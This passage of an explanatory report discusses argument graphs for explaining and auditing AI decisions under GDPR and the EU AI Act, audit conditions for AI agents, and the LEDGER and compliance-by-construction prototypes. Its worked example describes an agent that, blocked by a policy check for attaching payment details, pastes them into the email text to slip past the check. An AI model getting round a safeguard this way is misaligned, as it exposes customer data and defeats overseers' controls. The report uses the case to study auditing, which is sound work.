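- a missing argument, such as an exception in the bank's policy;
- a wrong score, such as a repayment score that rose because of a colleague's opinion.

The researchers should report results for each kind of error separately, because a graph might make wrong links easy to find without helping reviewers find wrong scores, and an average would hide the difference. Reviewers would also need the original file to compare with the record.

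Some of the records should contain no error, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted mistake. The test should also measure time, the effect of corrections, and mental effort, as Vasileiou and colleagues propose.

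## Legal duties and prototype records for AI agents

European law already gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. An argument graph is one possible way to comply, but neither of the two main laws requires one, and nobody has yet shown that such graphs help readers find more errors.

### The right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 15 lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most such cases, Article 22 also lets them contest the decision, give their view and have a human intervene.

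The leading ruling on Article 15 is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Its explanation didn't fit the refusal, because the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

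The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

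An expert for the Austrian court wanted CK to receive more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court didn't require this. If a company objects that answering would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A bank might therefore have to produce a full record for the authority and a short explanation for the applicant.

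An argument graph could serve both the applicant and the authority if the bank computes its decisions from it. Two or three arguments in plain language are concise enough for an applicant, and the authority could recompute the result from the scores and the semantics. A graph that only approximates another model would probably not be enough, because it doesn't describe the procedure the bank applied.

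It is less clear what happens when a language model supplies the scores. The scoring is part of the procedure, so if a sentence about religion raised a score but religion didn't appear in the graph, the applicant couldn't tell from the graph which of her data the bank had used.

The Court's suggestion about different data is also difficult to apply, because it concerns changes in a person's data, such as a debt ratio of 40% instead of 48%. Anyone can recompute the loan graph with a repayment score of 0.60 instead of 0.85. But unless a fixed rule converts the debt ratio into a score, the model would have to score the argument again when the ratio changes. The Dutch police program can compute exactly how a changed fact would affect its advice, because fixed rules connect the two.

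A bank may also be able to comply without a graph, for example by writing that it would have approved the loan at a debt ratio of 45% or less. This might satisfy a court, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the limit is 45% or whether the policy has an exception that covers her.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the 2024 *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even when a person such as a loan officer makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

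An argument graph could supply the main elements, at least if it is small or the bank picks out the decisive arguments. It doesn't show the system's role, so the applicant would also need to know whether the officer saw the recommendation before deciding and had the authority to reject it. If the officer refused the loan for her own reason, the graph would explain only the recommendation, unless she added that reason as an argument.

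Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses with this later date. But the postponement covers only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them.

The right may still have little effect before the end of 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover the lending system it uses today.

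### Five conditions for auditing an agent

Both of these rights concern a decision about one person. An AI agent may also edit files, make payments and send messages, and an auditor may need to reconstruct a whole series of such actions. Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into five conditions that the record has to meet:

| Condition | What the record must contain | What an argument graph adds |
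|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Every relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Nothing |
| Coverage of the whole run | Retries, approvals and handovers as well as the final action | Nothing, unless an argument happens to mention them |
| Checkable policies | Every detail on which compliance depends | How rules and exceptions lead to a verdict |
| Traceable responsibility | The chain from the user through the agent to each tool or service | Who put forward each argument or score, if the system stores this |
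| Resistance to tampering | A way to detect changes to the record | Nothing |

A graph helps mainly with the third condition, and only for some policies. If a policy requires the user's approval before the agent uses a certain tool, a program can check the log for the approval. Arguments become useful when a rule has exceptions or conflicts with another rule.

Even then, a graph may not show that the log lacks a detail needed to decide compliance. Grounded semantics may label an argument "undecided", but this means that the recorded arguments conflict, not that a detail is missing. If the log omits a customer's withdrawal of consent, the graph can return a definite but wrong verdict. The police program's stability test would help to catch such gaps.

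A graph can't show whether someone has tampered with the record, since a forged graph is as easy to recompute as a genuine one. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so a change breaks the chain. At the highest, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which seems small.

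They found no existing approach that meets all five conditions. Coverage and resistance to tampering were the most neglected conditions, and an argument graph helps with neither.

### An email that discloses customer data

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it shouldn't have. Suppose that the email went to a contractor about a repair at a customer's home, and that it mentioned her two missed payments. Company policy forbids sharing payment details outside the company. A complete log might contain these entries (the details are fictitious):

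1. The agent reads the customer's record.
2. It drafts an email with the whole record attached.
3. An automatic policy check blocks the email because the attachment contains payment details.
4. The agent removes the attachment and copies a summary of the record, including the missed payments, into the text.
5. The check, which scans only attachments, lets the email through.
6. The employee approves it and the agent sends it.

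A log with only the first and last entries would make this look like an ordinary email that an employee had approved. A reader can tell from the complete log that the agent bypassed the check, but not whether it meant to.

Now suppose that the agent must also build an argument graph, and may send the email only if the grounded extension contains the argument for sending it. The graph has three arguments:

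- **Send**: send the email, because the contractor needs the customer's details to arrange the repair.
- **Ban**: don't send it, because it contains payment details.
- **Approval**: the ban doesn't apply, because the employee approved the email.

Ban attacks Send, and Approval attacks Ban. The grounded extension is {Approval, Send}, so the agent sends the email. The auditor could already see in the log that the employee had approved it. From the graph, the auditor also learns that the agent treated this approval as an exemption from the policy, and can check that specific claim. If only the company's privacy officer can grant exemptions, the auditor adds that as an attack on Approval. The grounded extension then includes Ban and no longer includes Send. Using the critical questions for actions, the auditor would also ask whether an email with only the customer's name and address would have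 been enough.

| What the auditor wants to know | Complete log | Argument graph |
|---|---|---|
| What did the email contain, and who received it? | Yes | No |
| Did the check block an earlier draft? | Yes | Only if an argument mentions it |
| What reason did the agent record for setting the ban aside? | No | Yes |
| Did that reason influence the agent? | No | No |
| Did the employee read the email before approving it? | No | No |

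The company could investigate the fourth question by rerunning the agent without the employee's approval and checking whether the agent still tries to send the payment details. To answer the fifth, the company would have to ask the employee, although an approval two seconds after the draft appeared would be a strong hint.

### Linking an agent's claims to its records

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a working prototype from August 2026 that organises such logs for a reviewer. The prototype runs alongside an agent and records the agent's messages, commands, results and files from the session, so it doesn't rely on the agent to describe its own work. The reviewer starts from a claim in the agent's final answer and follows links back to the work behind it, for instance from a reported finding through a table to the original data.

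An ordinary program extracts the graph's records the same way every time, so this part of the graph is reliable. A second language model then groups the records into steps and draws the links between them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this structure, including any link labelled "supports", is an interpretation of the agent's work. They also store the second model's calls, which helps a reviewer tell whether a mistake came from the agent or from the graph.

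LEDGER stores links but doesn't compute which claims should be accepted. It has six types of link, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports", but none for attacks. If a test contradicts the agent's claim that its code works, the reviewer can open the result, but LEDGER has no rule for withdrawing the claim. For the email, LEDGER could connect the final message to the customer's record and the blocked draft, but the reviewer would have to work out what was wrong.

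Kim and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. The agent analysed air-quality data in one and changed code in the other. These examples show that the system can build usable graphs from real sessions, but they don't measure whether reviewers find more mistakes or work faster.

### Checking arguments before they enter the record

In April 2026, Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposed a stricter design for official decisions, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. A language model drafts the arguments, but a fixed program decides whether they may enter the record. The program checks that:

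- every claim has a link to evidence or a label that marks it as an assumption for a human to approve;
- the evidence comes from an authorised source;
- the argument includes all the required steps, such as checking the applicant's identity;
- any conflict between claims appears openly as an attack;
- the record identifies the model, the prompt, the documents it retrieved and any changes by a human editor.

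If a draft fails, the program lists its faults, and the model or a person revises it. Once a draft passes, an auditor can trace each claim to its evidence and to the reviewer who approved or changed it. This would help with the responsibility condition, which most argument graphs don't address.

The checks can't establish that the evidence supports the claim. In the email example, the agent could link "the ban doesn't apply" to the employee's approval, which is a genuine record from an authorised source. The claim would pass unless someone had also written a rule about who can grant exemptions. Moghaddam accepts that links to evidence don't guarantee correctness.

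In the published procedure, the system saves the record of how it produced an argument only after a draft passes. A designer should have it keep the rejected drafts too. Otherwise an auditor couldn't tell whether an argument passed on the first try or the model reworded it until the program accepted it.

Moghaddam offers a design and worked examples but no experiment. The design can store an attack but, like LEDGER, doesn't compute which arguments to accept. Moghaddam leaves richer ways of handling conflicting claims to future work. Because the graph already allows attacks, a developer could add grounded semantics fairly easily. Getting the model to include the strongest attacks would be harder.

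### Who should judge a challenge

Diakopoulos objects that AI systems can't and shouldn't judge challenges to their own decisions. A challenge is a dispute about facts and norms, and someone must have the power to settle it. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of real disputes, in which the organisations that ran the systems sometimes denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed. Better explanations wouldn't have solved these problems. Whoever reviews a decision needs access to the reasons behind it and the authority to change it.

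Supporters of argument graphs can reply that, if the semantics is public, the customer, the company and a court can each recompute the result on their own computers without relying on the system's judgment. The court can decide that an employee's approval doesn't lift the ban on sharing payment details, add that ruling to the graph and see that the argument for sending the email is no longer accepted. With a chain of thought, someone would have to ask the model to reconsider, and the model would then be evaluating its own reasoning.

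This reply works for the calculation, but most disputes are about what should go into the graph. A semantics can't determine whether the employee had the authority to waive the policy, or whether the policy was fair. It also can't make a company hand over the graph, although the Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets helps.

The choice of semantics can also favour one side. The hearing-loss program treats an employer as having done nothing wrong unless the user enters a failure, and a lending system could start every application at a score that favours refusal. A company should therefore publish its semantics, starting scores and defaults before any dispute, and the court should be free to reject them.
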